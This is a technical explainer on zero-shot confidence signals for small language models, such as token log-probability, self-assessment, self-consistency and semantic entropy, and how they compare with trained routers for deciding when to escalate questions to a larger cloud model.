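# Zero-shot confidence in small language models and its use for query routing

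## What does a small model decide when it keeps or passes on a question?

Query routing is the practice of choosing which of several language models should answer each question. The simplest setup has two models. A small one with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) runs on the user's laptop and costs almost nothing per question, while a much larger one runs in a data centre, where the provider charges for every call. The small model would get many more questions wrong if it answered them all, but sending every question to the large model means paying for answers the laptop could have given. Escalating a question means sending it from the small model to the large one, and the escalation rate is the share of questions escalated. "Small" has no fixed limit, but a range of roughly 0.3 to 14 billion parameters covers the models that can run locally or at low cost.

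Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, built this arrangement with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a single laptop and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the paid cloud model. One set of test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with ten answer options each. Qwen-2.5-7B, the best of the three small models, got 43.7% right, while Claude got about 79%. Qwen could therefore answer more than four in ten questions without Claude, but it is difficult to tell which ones.

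A router is any rule that decides whether a small model keeps a question or passes it on. The model only produces a number. A program makes the decision by comparing that number with a threshold that a person chose. How informative the number is depends partly on when the program reads it.

### Before the answer or after it

Some routers use the question to estimate which model it needs, then call only that model. This is fast. The router that Nguyen trained for comparison, which works from an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text), took less than a millisecond. But these routers must choose before any answer exists, so they can base their choice only on the question.

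A cascade runs the small model first on every question. A program then scores the answer and either returns it to the user or discards it and calls the large model. Because the program acts after the small model has answered, it has far more information to use, such as the probability the small model assigned to its own words, or whether a second attempt gives the same answer. But every question sent to the large model wastes a run of the small one, which on Nguyen's laptop meant waiting 1.5 to 4.8 seconds before the cloud model could start. Zhang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, consider cascades inefficient between a phone and the cloud for this reason. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adds that a cascade saves little when the small model often fails, since each failure still requires a full run of the large one. Both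 objections hold, but how much they matter depends on who pays for the small model. A wasted run adds to the bill on a rented server, but on a laptop the user already owns it takes seconds and a little electricity.

Self-assessment falls between the two designs. The program prompts the small model to assess whether it can answer the question and reads the probability of a YES, without waiting for the model to answer the question itself. This took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds in Nguyen's tests, and Nguyen suggests using it as a first filter, followed by a check of the finished answer.

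These estimates all concern only the small model, but an ideal router would compare it with the large one. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) defines an "easy" question as one on which the small model's response is close in quality to the large model's, however hard the question is. If the only aim is accuracy per dollar, a question that both models would get wrong is a poor candidate for escalation. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) found that a strong model's advantage over a weak one is largest on moderately hard questions and shrinks on the hardest, where both tend to fail. Even a router with a flawless measure of the small model's confidence would therefore escalate some questions that the large model also gets wrong.

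### With labelled examples and without

A supervised router learns from labeled past questions, where the label usually records whether the small model's answer was good enough. A zero-shot confidence signal needs no such examples. A new service can compute it from the small model itself, for instance from the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, starting with the first question it receives.

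Labeling a model's answers as right or wrong is harder than it sounds. For a multiple-choice test, a script can look for the letter in the model's response and compare it with the answer key. But in Nguyen's evaluation, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to grade 74% of Qwen's responses and 97% of those from Mistral-7B, many of which were badly formatted. When a second judge model checked 100 responses, the two judges disagreed on 13% of them. Nguyen estimates that training a router takes about $25 and two hours for each local model. That is a small sum, but it is harder to obtain enough questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

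Other routers learn from comparisons. Ding and colleagues let both models answer each training question, scored the responses with an automatic measure of text quality (the BART score), and labeled the question positive if the small model's response scored at least as high as the large one's. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, started from 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The votes cover so many models that the average pair accounts for less than 0.1% of them, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two as strong and the third as weak. They added about 1,500 questions with answer keys, and about 120,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 judged for around $700.

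Human votes can differ from an answer key because a voter can prefer a fluent response that is false. Zhang and colleagues object that such votes are subjective and inconsistent, and in their test a router trained on them did worse as the number of examples grew. They instead sample several answers from each model, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, and train a router to choose the model whose answers agree more. This router still requires training, but its labels come from the models' own uncertainty rather than from human votes or an answer key.

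### Ranking answers and reading scores as probabilities

Suppose the small model answers five questions and a signal gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in five; the exception is the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6. The signal's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so it measures discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A signal that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

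Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that eight in ten answers scoring 0.8 are correct. Five answers are too few to check this properly, but their averages illustrate the idea. The scores average 0.6, and three of the five answers are right, which is also 0.6. Halving every score keeps each pair in order, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but the average score falls to 0.3, far below the 0.6 share of right answers. Conversely, a signal that gives every answer 0.6 matches the success rate but has an AUROC of 0.5 (ties count as half), so it doesn't help in choosing what to escalate.

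Which property matters depends on the rule that uses the score. A program that escalates the lowest-scoring 40% of answers picks the same two before and after the halving, but one that escalates everything below 0.5 picks two before it and all five after. Nguyen's log-probability score is brought between 0 and 1 by an S-shaped function with two hand-chosen constants. These constants don't affect the AUROC that Nguyen reports, but they matter when someone sets a threshold.

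Any signal must also be compared with random routing, which escalates questions by chance. If the small model is right 40% of the time and the large one 80%, randomly escalating half the questions gives 60% accuracy on average. The signal's contribution is the accuracy it adds to that figure at the same escalation rate, because sending more questions to a better model raises average accuracy even when the questions are chosen at random.

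### The errors that stay on the laptop

If a router escalates a question that the small model answered correctly, the user loses a few seconds and a little money. Keeping a wrong answer is worse, because the user receives the error with no sign that it is doubtful, and the question never reaches the large model. With a threshold of 0.5, the router makes each mistake once on the five answers above. It needlessly escalates the question whose right answer scored 0.4, and it gives the user the wrong answer that scored 0.6, which a better large model would not prevent.

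The quality of the confidence signal therefore affects safety as well as cost. Nguyen concedes that a model can assign high probability to every word of a wrong answer, particularly on tasks where fluent wording is weak evidence of correctness. Average accuracy does not reveal this, because it counts an error scored at 0.95 the same as one scored at 0.55, which a slightly stricter threshold would have caught.

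Abstention, which means declining to answer instead of guessing, depends on the same signal and has the same weakness. It is the option left when the laptop is offline, when the question is too private to leave the device, or when the large model would probably fail too. Abstention also depends more on calibration. A rule such as "stay silent unless the answer has a 90% chance of being right" works only if about 90% of the answers scored at 90% are right, whereas escalating a fixed share of questions requires only a good ranking. Research on routers tends to leave abstention out. Wang and colleagues, for example, send every question to some model, and argue that a question no model can solve should still go to the stronger one because users would want it to try.

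### From FrugalGPT to routers in products

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades, an idea from earlier systems that sorted inputs into fixed categories, to commercial language models, whose prices at the time differed by up to two orders of magnitude. The system calls models in a set order. After each call, a small trained scorer rates the answer from 0 to 1, and the system stops at the first answer that clears that model's threshold. In one example, the task was to predict the direction of the gold price from news headlines. The system accepted an answer from the cheap model GPT-J if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it called a second model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the rest. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The better-known figure of "up to 98%" savings comes from a different operating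 point, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes. FrugalGPT was not zero-shot, because it used labelled data to train the scorer and to choose the thresholds and the order of the models.

In 2024 Ding and colleagues moved the routing decision ahead of the answer, using a small text-reading model as the router. They report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality, as measured by BART score, but the saving depended on the pair of models. With Llama-2 13B as the small model and GPT-3.5-turbo as the large one, calls fell by 22% and quality by up to 1%. RouteLLM followed in June 2024 with a router that estimates the probability that the strong model's response would win a comparison, and sends the question to that model when the estimate reaches a threshold. Ong and colleagues report that this cut costs by more than half on some benchmarks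 without a substantial loss of quality, and Nguyen treats their approach as the dominant one since. Methods that need no training developed during the same period. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* describes one, Agreement-Based Cascading, which escalates according to whether several responses to a question agree.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *RouterArena* that routing grew from a few academic routers in mid-2023 to more than a dozen publications by 2024, and that commercial routers arrived in 2025, including the one inside OpenAI's GPT-5. In October 2026, the network company Cloudflare had a router in public beta. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and the router uses the result to pick a model. In Cloudflare's own test, the router cost a third as much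 as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten points lower. These results cannot show how much the classifier contributed, because sending some requests at random to a cheaper model would also lower both cost and accuracy.

Wang and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs ran that comparison on six other commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat random routing between two well-chosen models at the same cost. They fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and the smallest gap was within the margin of error. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) describes a similar record for academic routers, citing a large benchmark on which several sophisticated routers did not consistently outperform simple baselines.

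Wang and colleagues' result is partly due to the pair of models they chose. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and costs 96% less, so a router has almost nothing to gain, and their own router did no better than random either. Yet when they replaced the cheaper model with a much weaker one, a router given each question's exact difficulty still did worse than random routing, because the hardest questions also tended to have the longest and most expensive answers. They define difficulty as the share of 26 models that fail a question. A cascade on a laptop uses more specific information, the answer that one small model has just produced.

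## Which confidence signals need no labelled examples, and how is each computed?

The usual zero-shot confidence signals all come from three procedures. A program can directly use the probabilities that a language model calculates for every token in its vocabulary each time it picks one. The program can also prompt the model to rate its own answer, or compare several of the model's answers to the same question.

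### The probabilities behind a single answer

The simplest signal is the mean token log-probability. If an answer has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can serve as a confidence score. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which average −0.34, and e^(−0.34) is 0.71. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, calls this score length-normalized probability and uses it to decide when a cheap model should pass a question on. Nguyen's S-shaped function, σ(2ℓ + 3), where ℓ is the mean log-probability, gives the same answer a score of 0.91. Neither score is necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

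The signal assumes that a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one continuation, while one that hasn't spreads it over several. This probability is only loosely connected to truth, because it belongs to a string of tokens and many strings can express the same claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options and the model only had to pick a letter. They would not expect this without the list, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would then compete for probability although both are correct. Their models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases, so the result is weakest for models small enough to run on a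 laptop.

Most models in everyday use have also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. This concentrates probability on those responses, whether or not they are likely to be true. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but flattening all the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests.

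The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token added. Dividing the log-probability by N, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, removes that penalty, but near-certain words can then raise the score of an answer that contains a doubtful one. If a model names the capital of Australia as "Sydney" with a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5. If it instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with the first five words almost certain and the last again at 0.5, the geometric mean rises to 0.89, even though the answer is still wrong and the model is just as unsure about the city.

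Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which they consider only sometimes true. On trivia questions, for example, where the correct answer is typically short, a long response may well be less reliable. Bouchard also tests the minimum token probability, which is 0.5 for both versions of the Sydney answer. Adding easily predicted words does not raise the minimum, but it drops just as far when the uncertain token is a harmless choice of wording, such as whether to begin with "The" or "It".

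Token entropy and the probability margin also use the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. At each position, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidate tokens, and the margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. The program averages either one over the answer. High entropy or a small margin indicates doubt, but one measure can indicate more doubt while the other indicates less. Suppose the model chooses the most likely token, which has a probability of 0.5. If two other tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.23 bits and the margin is 0.05. If five other tokens have probabilities of 0.1 each, the entropy rises to 2.16 bits, but the margin also rises, to 0.4. The log-probability of the chosen token is the same in both cases.

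In practice the program sees only the top few candidates. Bouchard requested 15 per position, but the service that ran the Llama models returned only five. He rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 and converts their entropy H into a confidence score, 1 − H / log K, where K is the number of candidates. The distribution with an entropy of 1.23 bits scores 0.68 if K is 15 and 0.47 if K is 5. A threshold chosen for one service may therefore fail on another, even with the same model.

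### Asking the model about itself

For self-assessment, Nguyen's prompt is "Are you confident you can answer this question correctly?" The program reads the log-probabilities of YES and NO at the first generated token and computes

P(YES) = exp(ℓ_YES) / (exp(ℓ_YES) + exp(ℓ_NO))

If the log-probabilities of YES and NO are −0.4 and −1.4, their probabilities are 0.67 and 0.25, and P(YES) is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.25) = 0.73. P(YES) depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so values of −4 and −5 also give 0.73. In that case, however, the combined probability of YES and NO is only 2.5%, and the model was almost certainly about to write something else. A program that relies on this signal should also check the combined probability.

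A model may also be biased towards YES on every question. A bias of constant strength makes the scores poorly calibrated but doesn't change their ranking. The larger weakness is that self-assessment, like any score computed before the model answers, can use only the question. Nguyen also tried adding retrieved reference text to the prompt.

Kadavath and colleagues studied the same idea in 2022 as P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, but they trained the model to estimate it. They sampled 30 answers to each question, so a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones gave 20 positive and 10 negative training examples. They used these examples to train an extra output layer along with the rest of the model. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks. With P(IK) training only on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter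 model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. These figures are therefore weak evidence about self-assessment without training.

The same paper introduced P(True), a score computed after the model answers. The prompt shows the question and the model's proposed answer, then offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to (A). Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but a model is also likely to find an answer plausible if it was likely to write it. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%.

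Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) in two ways. They showed the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them, which helped more on short answers than on code and worked mathematics. They also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, which improved calibration more than ranking. Only the second method requires labels. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also used up to 20 solved examples for its P(True) baseline and described the baseline as supervised, so the baseline's AUROC of 0.70 does not measure zero-shot performance.

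Verbalized confidence needs only the model's text, in which the model writes a number such as 0.8 or a phrase such as "highly likely" for the program to read. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models to do this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that prompts alone could work, which was useful because many commercial models did not expose their token probabilities. A one-stage prompt requests an answer and its probability together, while a two-stage prompt requests the probability in a second turn. The prompt can also ask for several guesses, each with its own probability. To turn phrases into numbers, Tian and colleagues used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase conveyed. They also tried assigning each phrase the fraction of answers carrying it that were correct, but that version needs labelled questions.

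For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-text answers, Tian and colleagues found a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.140 when they estimated confidence from ten sampled answers. With verbalized confidence, the error was 0.068 for a one-stage prompt and 0.131 for a two-stage prompt, so the prompt format matters a great deal. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, the one open model they tested, verbalized confidence also had the lower calibration error on TriviaQA but ranked answers worse, so a router that escalates a fixed share of questions would have done worse with it. This model, with 70 billion parameters, is also far larger than any that a router would treat as small.

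The stated number is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. If a model writes 0.9 after nearly every answer, the score is of little use for ranking its answers.

### Answering the same question again

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, while at higher values repeated runs can produce different answers. Self-consistency measures how much those answers agree. If the model has learned a fact, the randomness should rarely change its answer, whereas guesses should vary.

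*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Wang and others (a different group from the one that tested commercial routers). The method takes a majority vote among sampled answers, and the winning answer's share of the samples can serve as the confidence score. If five runs give D, A, B, D and C, then D wins with a score of 0.4. Tian and colleagues computed their baseline this way from ten samples and found that using 20 did not meaningfully improve calibration.

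Counting votes is simple when the answers are letters, but free text needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Nguyen generated one answer at temperature 0 and another at 0.7, then measured their overlap as the number of tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. This measure can score two contradictory answers higher than two wordings of the same answer. If each word counts as a token, "Paris" and "It's Paris" share one of two tokens and score 0.5, while "It opened in 1912" and "It opened in 1921" share three of five and score 0.6.

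Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this problem. The program samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a separate model judges. The score is then

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms. If the second answer is "It's Paris", the first two merge into a group with a probability of 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33. An entropy over the exact wordings would be 0.94 both times.

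This version requires token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group as that group's probability, so it needs only the generated text. It performed about as well. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) applies the discrete version to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Asked five times to choose the right ending for a passage, the model answered D, A, B, D and C. The correct answer was B. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three letters have 0.2 each, so the entropy is −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 1.92 bits. The maximum for five samples is 2.32 bits.

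Entropy uses the whole distribution of answers, whereas self-consistency uses only the share of the most common answer. The samples D, D, A, A and B would also give a self-consistency score of 0.4, but their entropy is 1.52 bits because the answers are less scattered. The two methods differ little when both scores come from counting samples. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) acknowledge that their version of semantic entropy is closer to self-consistency than to the original. They also divide the entropy by its maximum, log k for k samples, which turns 1.92 bits into 0.83 and lets them compare runs with different numbers of samples.

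Mudgal contrasts the 1.92 bits with the token entropy of the model's single answer, D, which was 0.000. On this reading, the model looked certain of each answer even though its answers disagreed, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. A token entropy of zero means that D had nearly all the probability, and sampling at Mudgal's temperature of 0.7 would favour D even more, so five runs should almost always have given five Ds. The program probably did not take both figures from the same distribution. The disagreement among the five answers is evidence of doubt, but the example is weak evidence that token probabilities would have missed it.

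The best evidence for semantic entropy comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested it on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with questions about trivia, biology, general knowledge and simple mathematics. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. It did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter models as on the largest. But they did not compare it with the mean log-probability of a single answer, which requires one run instead of ten.

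Grouping answers by meaning also introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their grouping was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which some samples gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and so reported uncertainty where there was none.

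Both sampling methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A misconception learned from the training data does not vary with the seed. Mudgal found the same problem with Gemma3-1B, whose repeated answers, including the wrong ones, were so consistent that the router had almost no signal to use.

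*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) mathematically divides total uncertainty about meaning into two parts, the spread of answers within one model and the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one. Semantic entropy is exactly the first part. Estimating the second would require considering many alternative versions of the model, which is very hard when it has billions of parameters.

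On the synthetic arithmetic problems used by Pishehvar and colleagues, token confidence ranked answers worse than chance in four measurements. They argue that token probabilities could in principle help when a model repeats a wrong answer, since it may give that answer's tokens only moderate probability.

### What the extra runs cost

| Signal | When the program can read it | Work for the small model | What the program needs |
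|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, token entropy, margin | After the answer | 1 answer | Token probabilities |
| Self-assessment | Before the answer | 1 token | Probabilities of YES and NO |
| P(True) | After the answer | 1 answer and 1 token | Probabilities of True and False |
| Verbalized confidence | With the answer or after it | 1 response, or 2 with a second turn | Text |
| Self-consistency | After all the samples | 2 to 10 answers | Text |
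| Semantic entropy | After all the samples | Usually 5 to 10 answers, plus grouping | Text; token probabilities are optional |

Bouchard excludes self-consistency and confidence requested after the answer from his tests, because further calls add to the cost that a cascade exists to reduce. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate when those calls cancel the saving altogether. Suppose the small model generates k answers to every question at a cost of 1 each, the large model costs γ per answer, and the router escalates a share r of the questions. The average cost per question is then k + rγ, while sending everything to the large model costs γ. Routing is cheaper only if

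γ > k / (1 − r)

If the router draws ten samples from the small model and escalates 30% of questions, it saves money only when the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. With a single sample, the threshold is about 1.4 times. Pishehvar and colleagues used one pair of models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. If cost is proportional to size, routing between that pair with ten samples saves money only if the router escalates fewer than about one question in six, however good the signal is.

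At the speeds Nguyen measured, generating ten extra answers one after another on the user's own laptop would take between 15 and 48 seconds. Generating them in parallel would shorten the wait if the laptop has enough memory.

Computing semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. Ten answers form up to 45 pairs, each of which must be checked in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation small because their comparison model had 1.5 billion parameters, while the model that generated the answers had up to 30 billion. But that comparison model would be larger than a one-billion-parameter model generating the answers. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the comparisons, so following their method on a laptop would mean calling a cloud model before deciding whether to escalate. Multiple-choice questions don't need a comparison model, since a program can compare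 the letters directly.

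## Do these signals match trained routers in a direct comparison?

Mean log-probability needs the least extra computation of the zero-shot signals, because the small model produces it while writing its answer. Nguyen compared it with a trained router on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered about 950 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 free-text questions from TriviaQA.

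The trained router is a logistic regression on question embeddings. If x is the embedding of a question, the router computes

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that this probability is high for questions the small model got right and low for those it got wrong. A script or the judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled each answer right or wrong. The router does not receive the small model's answer when it scores a new question.

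Nguyen describes this baseline as "RouteLLM-style", but it is much simpler than the original. Ong and colleagues trained four kinds of router on about 65,000 human comparisons. One gives more weight to comparisons on questions similar to the new one. Another uses a method from recommendation systems to score how well a vector for the model matches a vector for the question. The other two are fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, and Llama 3 8B, which is about as large as the models Nguyen's router serves. All four predict whether the strong model's response would beat the weak model's, whereas Nguyen's router predicts whether the small model is right.

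A more elaborate router might not have done much better on the same questions, however. Ong and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model a router closes:

(router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

They average this over ten escalation rates, and random routing scores about 0.5. Their four routers scored between 0.572 and 0.603 on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, after they added about 1,500 labelled MMLU questions to the training data. The kind of router made little difference once some of the training data resembled the test. But all four, like Nguyen's, work from the text of the question. Stronger trained estimators also use the small model's internal state, so beating a logistic regression on embeddings is little evidence that a signal would beat them.

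### Scores on familiar questions

The table gives the AUROC of each method. Nguyen trained the router on MMLU-Pro, so TriviaQA is out-of-distribution for it.

| Test | Log-probability | Trained router |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen | 0.714 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 0.650 | 0.644 or 0.662 |
| MMLU-Pro, Mistral | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| MMLU-Pro, average | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| TriviaQA, average | 0.782 | 0.546 |

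None of the MMLU-Pro scores is high. Even Qwen's log-probability ranks the wrong answer above the right one in nearly three in ten pairs.

Llama has two figures because Nguyen's main results include a second version of the trained router, which scored 0.662. That is above log-probability's 0.650 and contradicts the paper's claim that a router trained on 1,000 examples "never exceeds the zero-shot signal". In a blog post on the study, *Stop Training Your LLM Router*, Nguyen lists only the 0.644 for Llama and writes "Logprob wins. Everywhere." The average of 0.662 in the table also uses the lower Llama figure, and would be 0.668 with the higher one.

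The differences are too small to show that either method is better, so "matches" is a fair description of the results. By the usual formula, an AUROC near 0.7 measured on 950 questions has a sampling margin of about ±0.03. The margin on the difference between two such scores is about ±0.05 if they are uncorrelated, and smaller if they are positively correlated. Qwen's gap of 0.049 is therefore borderline, while the gaps for Llama and Mistral are well within the margin.

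The grading adds more doubt, since Claude judged 97% of Mistral's responses and a second judge disagreed with it on 13% of a sample. Nguyen puts the resulting uncertainty at about ±0.05 for any single AUROC but considers the comparisons between signals robust. There is a good argument for this if the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose a share α of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share β of those labelled wrong are really right. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, then

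measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Random labeling errors move every signal's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they cannot change which signal scores higher. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, the factor is 0.8, and a true gap of 0.061 shrinks to 0.049, the gap measured on Qwen.

The argument fails if the judge's mistakes depend on how answers are worded. A judge that is lenient with fluent wrong answers would tend to accept those to which the small model gave high probability. This would raise the AUROC of log-probability more than that of the trained router, which works from the question. There is no evidence that this happened, but it could explain a lead of a few hundredths in AUROC on judged answers.

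Nguyen also trained the router on 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and about 1,000 labelled questions. With 25 questions, its AUROC differed by as much as 0.27 from one small model to another. Such variation is expected because an embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers, so a regression can fit 25 examples perfectly in many ways, most of which will not work on new questions. The router scored above log-probability at some of the small training sizes, probably by luck. Its scores settled at around 250 examples and hardly improved after that.

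Nguyen takes the flat curve as a reason not to train at all. It also means that a service can get most of this router's benefit from 250 labels, which would cost roughly $6 at Nguyen's price of about $25 per 1,000 if the cost is proportional. The flat curve also suggests that more labels of the same kind would not help, because the limit lies in the embedding or in the simple regression fitted to it.

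Nguyen says that the code, the data and a database of results are public, and that a reader can use the database to verify every number in the paper in five minutes without running a model. This check would catch arithmetic errors, but someone would have to grade the responses again to find out whether the judge favoured fluent answers.

### After the move to TriviaQA

Nguyen then applied the router trained on MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA without retraining it. The router's AUROC fell to between 0.512 and 0.564, close to chance, while that of log-probability rose to between 0.717 and 0.833. The lowest log-probability score is 0.15 above the router's highest, a gap too large for sampling and random grading errors to produce.

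Ong and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2024. Their routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes scored between 0.473 and 0.524 on MMLU, where random routing scores 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the routers scored between 0.438 and 0.475, slightly worse than random. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how little the test questions resembled the training data. Using embeddings, they measured a similarity of 0.48 for MMLU and 0.49 for GSM8K, compared with 0.61 for MT Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions on which three of the four routers beat random routing.

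They also found that the routers' low scores were easy to raise. The MMLU questions that raised them to about 0.6 made up less than 2% of the training data. On GSM8K, adding general chat questions judged by GPT-4 raised the scores to between 0.531 and 0.622, although these questions were not chosen to resemble school mathematics. Nguyen's router had no labels from TriviaQA, so its near-chance scores apply to a service that has just started receiving a new kind of question and has not yet labelled any.

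*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) roughly compares the two approaches on trivia when the trained method is at less of a disadvantage. On Falcon-7B-instruct, embedding regression, a trained method, had an AUROC of 0.728 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.705 for a zero-shot score based on the answer's least likely token. On three other sets of questions, the trained method was ahead by 0.001 to 0.033. All four differences are within margins of about 0.05, so this is another tie. It is the closest parallel to Nguyen's MMLU-Pro result, but not a replication, because the model is different and the zero-shot score uses one token, while Nguyen averages over all of them.

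Nguyen tested transfer only from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA, which differ in topic, question format and answer format. Training a router on TriviaQA and testing it on MMLU-Pro would show whether the collapse happens in both directions. Training a router on MMLU-Pro's science questions and testing it on the law questions would show the effect of changing the topic but not the format.

### Question-side and generation-side signals

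Nguyen explains the results by what each signal measures. A question-side signal, like the trained router, uses only the text of the question. A generation-side signal, such as log-probability, uses what the small model does in response. The questions "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" have similar embeddings, so a router trained on embeddings will give them similar scores. But if the small model knows only one of the capitals, its answers may have very different probabilities.

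According to Nguyen, the trained router learned which MMLU-Pro questions are easy, not which ones this particular model can answer. Experiments with new models support this. Ong and colleagues tested their routers, without retraining, on two pairs of models absent from the training data: Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. All four routers scored between 0.656 and 0.772 on MT Bench, against about 0.5 for random routing. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, 2025) likewise found that confidence estimators trained for one language model worked on others, as long as the dataset stayed the same. A router that works for models it wasn't trained on must rely largely on what makes questions hard for language models in general.

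Log-probability has no parameters fitted to the old questions, so it has nothing that a new dataset can make obsolete. Its performance still depends heavily on the kind of question, or the kind of answer required, since its average AUROC rose by 0.10 when the questions changed. Nguyen therefore goes too far in concluding that the signal holds up under such a change because it "does not depend on the input distribution at all".

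Part of the rise could come from lucky guesses. A blind guess on MMLU-Pro is right one time in ten. If Qwen either knows an answer or guesses blindly, its accuracy of 43.7% means it knows 37.4% of the answers and guesses another 6.3% correctly. About one in seven of its right answers would then be a guess, with a score no better than a wrong answer's. By the formula for labelling mistakes, with α at 0.143 and β at 0, these guesses would lower an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.714. TriviaQA has no answer options, so blind guesses there are almost never right.

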